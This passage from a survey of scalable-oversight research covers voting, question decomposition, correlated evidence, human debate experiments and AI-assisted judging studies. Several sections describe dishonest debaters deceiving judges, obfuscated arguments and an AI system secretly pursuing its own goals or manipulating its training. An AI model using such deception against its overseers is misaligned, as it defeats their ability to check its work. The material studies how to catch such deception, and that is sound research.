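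Shared bias can violate either of two conditions of the theorem. The first is that $p$ must exceed one half on each question, not just on average. Evaluators who are right on 95% of checks may all be wrong on the same 5%, and then a thousand of them do no better than one. The second is independence, which fails, for example, when everyone on the panel reads the same misleading summary before voting. If such a shared influence misleads the majority with probability $s$, the majority is right at most $1-s$ of the time. Agreement alone cannot reveal these problems, because evaluators can also be unanimous when they are all wrong. Replacing people with AI raters does not restore independence, because models with similar training tend to share biases too.

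### A million steps without a mistake

Where the theorem's conditions hold, splitting and voting can work on very long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. A system that gets 1% of moves wrong will fail after about a hundred moves on average.

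The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the position after it. For every move, the system collected answers until one of them was $k$ votes ahead of all others. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the right move wins with probability

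$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Raising this probability to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect run. Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of around one in a thousand. At exactly one in a thousand, a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of finishing the puzzle, a lead of two gives 35%, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. With a lead of three, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

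The model's errors were still not fully independent. In a trial, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, and it got no move wrong both times. During the full run, however, it repeatedly made errors at a few positions for no apparent reason, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Very long or badly formatted answers were often signs of confused reasoning, and discarding them removed some of these repeated errors. Meyerson and colleagues warn that in a long task, one step with an abnormally high error rate can make the whole process fail.

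The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every step has one right answer, and correct votes match exactly. The researchers knew the right moves, so they could measure the error rate before they began. They also supplied the strategy, so there were no votes on how to split the problem. They leave steps that require "insight" to later work, and expect some of the uncertainty in those steps to be irreducible.

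Deciding how many false alarms to accept for each prevented death is a different kind of step, because two people can disagree about it without either being mistaken. If Anna would accept 10 and Ben 40, a vote among people like them shows which number is more popular but doesn't correct anyone's error.

### Estimating a quantity from its parts

Psychologists and forecasters split questions into parts for people to answer decades before anyone proposed doing so to supervise AI. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 business-school students to estimate quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid colour film that Americans used in 1970 (51 million). Half of the students, chosen at random, gave a direct estimate. For the film question, the others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of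 families with a camera, the share of those families that had a Polaroid, the number of packs used per owner and the share of film that was colour. The researchers then calculated the total from these estimates.

To compare errors across problems, the researchers divided the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a score of 1 is perfect and 10 means ten times too high or too low. In one group of students, splitting the question cut the median error from 21.1 to 2.1 for film and from 103.2 to 2.1 for the weight of tobacco grown in a year. The gains on tobacco were smaller in the other two groups (from 18.0 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7). Splitting did worse in only one of 13 comparisons. It made almost no difference to the easiest question, the number of families in the country, where the typical error was already small.

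The researchers had written these splits themselves, without knowing the answers. Eleven students who were asked to split two problems on their own did worse than 11 others who were given a split, although the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, went on to ask when splitting helps. They suspected that it works mainly for very large, unfamiliar numbers, for which people have no intuition, and tested this with 280 people and ten problems. Some of their results, on the same scale of error:

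| Quantity (United States) | True value | Error, direct | Error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

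Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities and increased it for three of the four small ones. The Argentine question went wrong because the parts were no easier than the whole. People disagreed about each part as much as they had about the total, and their median estimate of the US population was itself off by a factor of nearly two. (Researchers struggle with large numbers too. The 1975 paper misprinted the true answer to one question as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the figure without comment.)

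Shared errors are especially damaging when estimates are multiplied. If two estimates are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. If five estimates are each off by a factor of 1.2 in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 2.5 if all five are too high. MacGregor's later review chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also identifies multiplication as the form of splitting most sensitive to correlated errors.

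People did not seem to notice when their estimates were bad. Those who answered split questions expected 33% of their estimates to fall within 10% of the truth, but 9% did. For direct questions, the figures were 39% and 11%. So an evaluator's confidence in a total she built from parts is weak evidence that the total is right.

### Leaving the combination to a formula

In these experiments, people supplied the parts, which were then combined by arithmetic. There is also good evidence for dividing the work this way when the parts are ratings of quality or severity. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which expert doctors scored particular features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was often fatal at the time, and then rated its overall severity. Their overall ratings had practically no relation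 to how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined their scores for the features did predict survival.

Dawes concluded that experts are much better at choosing and scoring the relevant factors than at combining them. He compared human judges with simple formulas in five studies, measuring accuracy by correlation, where 0 means no relation to the outcome and 1 means a perfect one. Even a formula that gave every factor equal weight beat the average judge in every study. Two of the studies predicted graduate students' first-year grades. Equal weights scored 0.60 in both, while the judges scored 0.33 in one and 0.37 in the other. The gap was small for predicting whether doctors would diagnose a psychiatric patient as neurotic or psychotic, 0.34 against 0.28. It was large when the judges were a university admissions committee, 0.48 against 0.19, but the committee's figure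 came from only 23 students.

A formula fitted to a judge's past ratings usually predicted outcomes better than the judge did. The formula applies her usual weights without the noise in her ratings. Her weights were not especially good, since formulas with random weights of the correct sign did about as well. A reward model may smooth out its evaluators' noise in the same way, but not their shared biases.

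Equal weighting works when a higher value of each factor is better (or worse) regardless of the others. It also lets strength on one factor make up for weakness on another. That is reasonable for a student with high test scores and middling grades, but not for a screening review that misreports its largest trial, even if it scores well on style and coverage.

Dawes gives an example of separating facts from values. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with one more likely to stop an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected that the new bullet would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve, and asked the experts only to rate each bullet on those criteria: stopping power, serious injury and danger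 to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion should count, so the psychologists weighted them equally. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people seriously, and the city council and the other parties accepted it. This compromise was easier to reach because the properties that stop an attacker turned out to differ from those that cause the worst injuries. If greater stopping power had always meant worse injuries, equal weights would have imposed a particular view of the trade-off.

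Some psychologists would let a person make the overall judgement, provided that the parts are scored first. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) begins with interviews that Kahneman redesigned for the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers had been rating recruits on a general impression, which predicted their later performance poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, such as punctuality and sociability, and the simple average of the scores predicted performance better. An intuitive rating made *after* the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

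Errors on separate questions can lean the same way because people form an overall impression early and interpret everything else to fit it. An investor who has just seen an impressive product demonstration, for example, may rate the company's managers too generously. Kahneman and his co-authors therefore recommend choosing a handful of questions in advance, having people answer each on its own evidence without hearing one another's views, and discussing the overall decision only after every question has been scored. In AI evaluation, the person checking the arithmetic would not know beforehand that a colleague admired the literature search. Support for the method comes mainly from hiring. An investment firm that used it to choose companies named several decisions it thought had improved, but Kahneman and his co-authors expect measurable effects to take years to appear.

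### When the split changes the answer

All of this assumes that a split leaves the question itself unchanged. In practice, describing the same possibility in more detail can make it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler built a theory around this finding in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description $A$ has some degree of support $s(A)$, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems, and people judge the probability of $A$ rather than its alternative $B$ as

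$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

When someone unpacks a description into components, its total support generally rises, because the list brings to mind possibilities that the short description did not. Suppose an evaluator gives "the review contains a serious error" a support of 30 and "it contains no serious error" a support of 70, so she puts the chance of an error at 30%. Someone then asks her about "a serious error in the search, the study summaries, the arithmetic or anywhere else". This is the same event, but if the components together have a support of 45, her estimate rises to 39%. Unpacking "no serious error" would lower her estimate.

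Tversky and Koehler found that the probabilities people assign to the parts tend to add up to more than the probability they assign to the whole. A debater who writes the sub-questions could use this effect to sway a judge without saying anything false. Tversky and Koehler also found that the effect is smaller when people judge frequencies, so asking how many of 100 similar reviews would contain an error may be safer than asking for the probability that this one does.

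People also overlook what a split leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, ending with one for "all other problems". *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed people, including experienced mechanics, trees of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how many of 100 failures each branch would account for. Some people saw the full tree with seven branches, and others saw it with three removed. The causes on the missing branches then belonged under "all other problems", but people were quite insensitive to the omission.

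The same study found that people considered a branch more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one, but that adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. How a designer adds detail therefore matters as well as how much.

Later researchers accepted that people neglect missing branches and tried to explain why. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possibilities: that people fail to think of causes the tree leaves out, that they are unsure which causes belong under which heading, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have made it nearly complete. The third is a particular worry when an AI system proposes the sub-questions, because an evaluator who trusts the list has little reason to look for gaps.

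Splitting a question can distort value judgements in a similar way. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that people gave a consideration more total weight when it was presented as several separate components. Suppose a patient divides 100 points between the benefits and harms of screening and gives the harms 40. If the form instead lists false alarms, needless operations and anxiety separately, she might give those three a total of 60. A garage could find out which version of the fault tree led to better estimates by counting its cars, but there is no such count for the patient's values, so it isn't obvious that either 40 or 60 is her real view.

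An experimenter can at least detect the problem by splitting the same question in two ways and comparing the answers, but resolving the difference is harder. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an earlier experiment in which people who had reached different estimates of one quantity by different methods mostly settled on a number in between. This is sensible if both estimates are noisy, but works poorly if the form of one question caused the difference.

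### Evidence that fails together

Even when people judge every part well, someone still has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of scalable oversight cannot do this for some of the questions that matter most to AI developers. They consider a developer who uses AI agents to study whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goal, and must then turn a large body of research into one overall probability.

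Suppose the agents produce ten papers, and each presents evidence that is twice as likely if the new system is safe as if it is not. Someone who starts out undecided and treats the papers as independent multiplies the ten factors of two and gets odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety, or a risk of about 0.1%. But the papers may all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way, the risk is about 5%, some fifty times higher. Each paper may have described its own uncertainty correctly, because the error comes entirely from multiplying the factors as if the papers were independent.

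Such correlations can arise because the agents are copies of one model, the human reviewers share biases, or the papers share methods. Comparing papers two at a time reveals some of these links, such as a shared technique, but misses others. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the results match, any two of the three records are independent, but together they determine the third. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

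Some of the parts are also still fuzzy. For example, one sub-question might be how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much larger one. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate any conclusion that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues add that most protocols combine the answers simply, as in a deductive argument, without properly accounting for correlated uncertainty. Limiting an argument's sensitivity to errors, as Li and colleagues propose, does not solve this problem, because a single mistake that affects 17 papers may overturn a conclusion that could withstand 16 separate mistakes.

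A developer could try to simplify the problem by having an agent pick out the few most important papers. This would leave fewer correlations to track, but the developer would have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues see more promise in borrowing from forecasting and safety engineering. Some safety engineers already use networks of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

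Bowkis and colleagues require that people judge each part of a useful split more reliably than the whole, but this condition is too weak for some aggregation rules. If people judge a whole question correctly 60% of the time and each of its 20 parts correctly 95% of the time, the split meets the condition. But if all 20 answers have to be right and errors are independent, it succeeds only 36% of the time. To match the 60% accuracy of direct judgement, people would need to get each part right about 97.5% of the time ($0.6^{1/20}$). Nobody has measured how reliably people judge either whole questions or their parts in AI safety research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting with questions that experts can already answer, and testing how much different ways of splitting them help non-experts.

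## Experiments in which people play every role

Researchers began running tests of roughly this kind in 2018, though on puzzles, short stories and film reviews instead of AI safety research. The language models of the time could not sustain a debate, so people played the parts meant for AI systems. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell compare this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of a computer, except that here nobody hides the substitution. Using people also isolates one source of error, because if two people debate and a third picks the wrong side, the mistake cannot come from machine learning.

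### What makes a good test

The screening review would make a poor first experiment because nobody knows for certain whether its conclusion is right, so nobody could score the judges. Irving and Askell want a question whose answer the experimenters know and the judge does not. The false answer must be plausible, or the honest side will win however bad the judge is. The debaters must know more than the judge, or the experimenter could ask her instead. The full argument for the right answer must also be too long to fit in the debate, because a debater who can write out a complete proof doesn't need the back-and-forth.

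The judge needs some facts she can check. If two people saw how a coin landed and she did not, their arguments won't help her decide which of them is lying. The liar also must not have "tells", such as a shaky voice or a long pause before answering, because an AI system might not have them.

Even when a task meets all these requirements, the share of debates that honest debaters win can be misleading. Irving and Askell ask instead whether the winning strategy is honest. Suppose there are ten ways to argue for a false answer, and only one of them works, but it works every time. If human liars choose among the ten at random, the honest side wins 90% of debates. An AI system trained to win would learn to use the one that works every time, and the honest side would never win. Experimenters therefore have to train the debaters, or select the ones who win most, before they measure the judges. Even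 then, the debaters may not have found the most effective lie.

### A picture game and two expert debates

Irving and Askell first tried a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. One debater tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. They can draw rectangles on the photograph and say anything about what is inside them. At the end, each may show the judge a single pixel, which is the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie.

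In one example, the picture shows a puppy, and the honest player outlines a long, floppy ear. The liar outlines part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest player replies that part of the cat's head would then be where there is only brick. The liar claims that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks, so the honest player marks the place where the bricks would have to end. That place is all one colour, and the liar resigns.

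The honest player won most of these informal games by narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could settle it. Irving and Askell were still wary of the result, because a judge could expose the liar just by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People struggle to invent details that quickly, but an AI system might not.

They also staged debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. The first debate was about whether PP and BPP, two classes of problems that programs can solve by making random choices, are probably equal. The judge chose the liar after misunderstanding the question. Because the judge had said little during the debate, the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding, which would have been easy to correct.

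In a second debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. The liar described a fast method, and the honest expert objected that one of its steps broke the rule that probabilities must add up to one. The judge could check that rule against a sentence from Wikipedia. The judge and several people who later read the transcript all identified the honest expert. Two debates on different topics cannot show that the judge's questions led to the correct verdict. Irving and Askell offer the transcript only as an illustration.

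### A threshold for judges

These trials did not show how good a judge has to be for debate to help. Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies the judge's existing ability, so it would help judges above some level of ability and harm those below it. Debate would improve the answers of a judge who gives up a bias when someone points it out, but worsen those of a judge who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed, because the debaters would learn to confirm them.

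Irving and Askell call their threshold, the level of ability above which debate helps judges and below which it harms them, "only intuition". Condorcet's theorem has a similar threshold, a 50% chance of being right, but that one is proved. A wide range of abilities could separate the judges whom debate helps from those it harms, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Irving and Askell also do not know whether most people are above or below the threshold. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare how judges of different abilities do with and without a debate.

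### Solving problems by relay

Ought, a non-profit that studied factored cognition, tested whether people could divide up the work of solving a problem. From September to November 2018, it asked programmers to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require both an insight and a working program. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed the problem over to someone who had not seen the earlier work.

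In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report that 103 programmers spent a combined 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They estimate that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. The relays spent an average of 72 minutes on each, so they probably lost a lot of time in the handovers. But Goldhaber and Evans did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and Ought (2018) noted that some players could not have solved the problems by themselves. Also, only 25 of the problems received at least five attempts.

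The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably in part because of a faulty line of code that no player found in their ten-minute turn. One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and spending a whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had already separated out a small job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, that did not require understanding the full problem. Goldhaber later wrote that there was little to conclude about factored cognition, because the failures might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

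Ought also tried a stricter form of splitting, in which people answered separate sub-questions in a tree. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mainly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds for each contribution. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The slowness makes factored cognition hard to test with people, though it would matter less in amplification, where models do most of the work.

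### Judging an argument one step at a time

In March 2019, Ought switched from producing answers in pieces to judging them in pieces, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which two experts gave different accounts of what a critic thought of a music album. One expert was honest and the other tried to deceive the judge, who could read only 650 characters of the critic's review. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and a different judge chose between their answers to each question in the same way.

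One of these trees grew to 42 sub-questions. Over two months, 22 people completed 195 assignments on it without reaching a verdict. Ought acknowledged it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, and changed the rules so that the experts explored only one branch, much as debaters do.

Ought's next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), used much smaller trees. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then wrote sub-claims to support the claim and backed each one with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

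No judge saw the review or the full argument. Some saw one sub-claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the sub-claims were true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. For comparison, it also asked judges about the claim alone, and about the claim with quotations but no sub-claims. It collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 false.

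| What judges saw | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| One step of an argument with sub-claims | 42% | 91% | 69% |

Quotations seem to have helped. Adding sub-claims made little further difference, and Ought does not treat the gap between the last two rows as established. No group judged a whole argument at once, so the experiment cannot show whether splitting arguments up helped or hurt.

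The figures are also optimistic, because Ought chose the rule for combining judges' estimates in each row after seeing the data. Several people judged each step, and they often disagreed widely. Two other rules reduced the 69% to 59% and 55%, not far above chance. The rule that produced the 69% in effect let the most sceptical judge of each step decide. This may have worked because judges tended to believe what they read, since their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including those with false claims. The rule can offset that tendency, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

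Ought also examined nine false claims that judges accepted under another rule. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a critic was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims correctly described the film's politics and the critic's excitement that it was spreading, but the critic was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and no sentence in the review stated what the argument had left out.

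Ought concluded that judging arguments step by step can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps. It suggested larger trees and rebuttals in the critic's own words. It also warned against applying the results to claims in general, because its employees had written the claims and the arguments and knew the experiment's purpose.

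### Written arguments about short stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University and elsewhere tested whether opposing arguments help people who can see the source but have too little time to read it. The questions were about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Fourteen hired writers argued for one or the other in up to 500 characters, with one to three excerpts as evidence. When a judge accepted an argument, its writer earned 50 cents if the answer was wrong and 10 cents if it was right.

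The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, the judges were right 68.0% of the time when they had only the story, 73.3% when they also had the excerpts, and 71.7% when they had the story, the excerpts and the arguments. The pattern was the same on the other questions, so the excerpts helped but the arguments added nothing. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

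The arguments contained no responses to each other, which might explain why they failed to help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Bowman, a member of the team, wrote in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022) that they wanted a quick indication of whether longer debates would work on this task.

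This time the researchers chose the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers also tried rewarding judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, and the judges gave wrong answers 13.7% of the time without arguments and 13.3% with them. Poor writing does not seem to explain why the arguments didn't help, since the researchers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average.

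### Live debates about stories the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) obtained a better result with stories from the same collection. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 members of New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. The judge saw the debaters' arguments but not the story, apart from short quotations that the debaters chose and the software marked as genuine. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The judge asked questions, gave a probability for each answer and decided after every round whether to continue. Debaters defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, so the software released both speeches together.

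For comparison, the researchers used *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Perfect judges would probably have been right only about 92.5% of the time, because some official answers were ambiguous or wrong.

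The difference of ten percentage points is statistically significant ($p = 0.04$), but with samples of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers also did not assign all the sessions at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the participants changed in between.

The judges' confidence was less impressive than their accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored each judgement as

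$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have done better by refusing to take a side, and those in debates did only slightly better than that. Part of the reason was overconfidence. When judges of debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, and being 95% sure of the wrong answer scores −4.3.

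The researchers then looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts, about 25 in each format. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. A quarter of the failed debates ended after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in such cases.

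Accuracy varied widely between judges. The best two judged 36 debates in total and were right in all of them. This fits the idea that how well debate works depends on the judge's ability, but it does not test Irving and Askell's conjecture, which also predicts that some judges would do worse with a debate than without one.

### Why the results differ

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
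|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Quotations only |
| Exchange | One argument per side | Arguments and rebuttals | Until the judge stops it |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison | Story and excerpts | Story and excerpts | One expert, assigned the wrong answer half the time |
| Accuracy, with debate and without | 71.7% and 73.3% | 72.2% and 74.8% | 84% and 74% |

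Michael and colleagues offer three explanations. In a fixed-length debate, nobody can challenge the final statement, whereas their debaters always had to expect another round. Their judges could also ask about anything unclear. Finally, judges who can see the story may learn more from skimming it than from reading arguments about it, while judges who cannot see it have to rely on the debaters.

The studies also tested different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen excerpts, and Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts are better than one who may be lying. It could well be that arguments add nothing and that two opposed experts are still better. Michael and colleagues had no group of judges who saw only the quotations, so some of the benefit of their debates may have come from the debaters' choice of evidence rather than their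 arguments.

Which result matters more depends on how much of the evidence the evaluator can examine. An evaluator who has all eighty pages of the screening review and an afternoon to check them is more like the judges Parrish and colleagues studied. If the conclusion rests on thousands of papers that only the AI system has read, she is more like the judges in the live debates.

### What human debaters cannot show

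These experiments can reveal flaws in how people judge, such as failing to notice when evidence is missing, stopping too early and trusting their own verdicts too much. They can also reveal ways to deceive a judge, which an AI system could probably use too. For example, human debates about physics led Barnes and Christiano to worry about obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues did not find such arguments a significant problem, but their debaters could settle disputes by quoting the story they were debating, while the physics questions were deliberately tricky.

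Failing to find a trick is much weaker evidence than finding one. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed a winning strategy or given up too soon. An AI system can play far more debates than a student, and training reinforces whatever wins. Michael and colleagues expect a thorough search for such strategies to become practical only with capable AI debaters.

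Irving and Askell therefore worry most about methods that succeed in these experiments but later fail. They expect a method's failure to be more reliable evidence than its success, and comparisons between methods to carry over to AI better than accuracy figures. For example, a finding that judges do better when they can ask questions might hold for AI debaters even if the 84% figure does not.

Human debaters also have a limited kind of advantage over the judge. In the live debates, they had read a story that the judge had not, and they could usually settle the question by revealing about 3.5% of it. Michael and colleagues leave open whether debate can bring out knowledge that an AI system has absorbed from many examples and cannot support by quoting a short passage.

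## Experiments in which AI models help people judge

By 2022, language models could discuss law, medicine or a long story well enough that researchers no longer needed people to play the AI system. Researchers could test whether someone who knows less than a model can use its help without accepting its mistakes. The usual design is *sandwiching*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model knows more about the subject than the participants but less than the experts. The participants answer questions with the model's help, and researchers check their answers against the experts'. In the screening example, people with no medical training would use a model to judge reviews on which epidemiologists already agree. If a method works in such a test, developers have some reason to try it on questions that no expert can settle.

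### Early results

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people use an unreliable chatbot to help answer exam questions from many academic subjects, and questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. On both tasks, people with the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examining the chatbot had helped, for instance when participants asked for specific facts before asking for an answer.

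In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models debate about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The study also tested consultancy, in which one model is the only expert. Judges agreed more often with more capable consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

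In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen and colleagues (2024) split model-written programs into parts to help people repair them. Models' solutions to programming problems often contain errors that non-experts struggle to find. The researchers recorded how easily people repaired programs split in different ways, and used these records to steer a model towards splits that made repair easier. With the improved splits, non-experts solved 33.3% more problems, worked about three times as fast and matched experts who had no help. Programming suits this approach because anyone can run a repaired program to see whether it works.

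### Knowing the answer already

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data of Bowman and colleagues. They found that, on the academic questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly than those who had one or none. Cross-examination does not explain this pattern, which also appeared in a replication. Some of the gain could have come from a simpler strategy in which participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest.

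Suppose a model is right on 65% of questions, and a participant already knows the answers to 30% of them, regardless of whether the model does. If she defers to the model on everything else, her accuracy is

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.65 \approx 0.76$$

She beats the model by about 11 percentage points without judging any of its arguments. The advantage disappears once the model has all the information she has, so such a result is weak evidence about whether people could oversee a more capable system.

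The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People may have talked longer about the questions they found hardest, in which case the long conversations did not cause the errors. The explanation also fits the stories less well, because nobody could have known in advance what happened in them.

### An assistant that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on which participants' knowledge would help very little. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's direct answer was right on three of the four. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the model was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.) Participants gave a probability for each option, talked with the model for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities.

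Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. If they had accepted every answer the model gave, they would have been right 75% of the time. The published figures imply that they got the right answer 72 of the 192 times the model was wrong, but rejected its answer roughly 100 of the 576 times it was right.

Some of those 72 successes involved little oversight. In 20 of them, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people competently.

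Two biases make such errors hard to catch. *Automation bias* is assuming that a machine's answer is correct and paying too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is more general, and means favouring information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias can lead to confirmation bias. For example, an evaluator might accept the screening review's conclusion because an AI system produced it, and then read each study summary as further support.

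Deferring to the model is often sensible, since someone who is right 55% of the time does better by trusting a source that is right 75% of the time. But oversight is meant to catch the 25% of cases where the model is wrong, and in those cases the participants still moved towards its answer. After the conversation, the odds they gave to the model's answer had risen by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

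Recchia and colleagues tried to reduce confirmation bias by showing half of the participants the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. Those participants moved less towards the model's preferred answer, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The second finding came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Overall, participants who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

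More time and web access might have helped, so the researchers ran a longer study. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on similar subjects, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". One group also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

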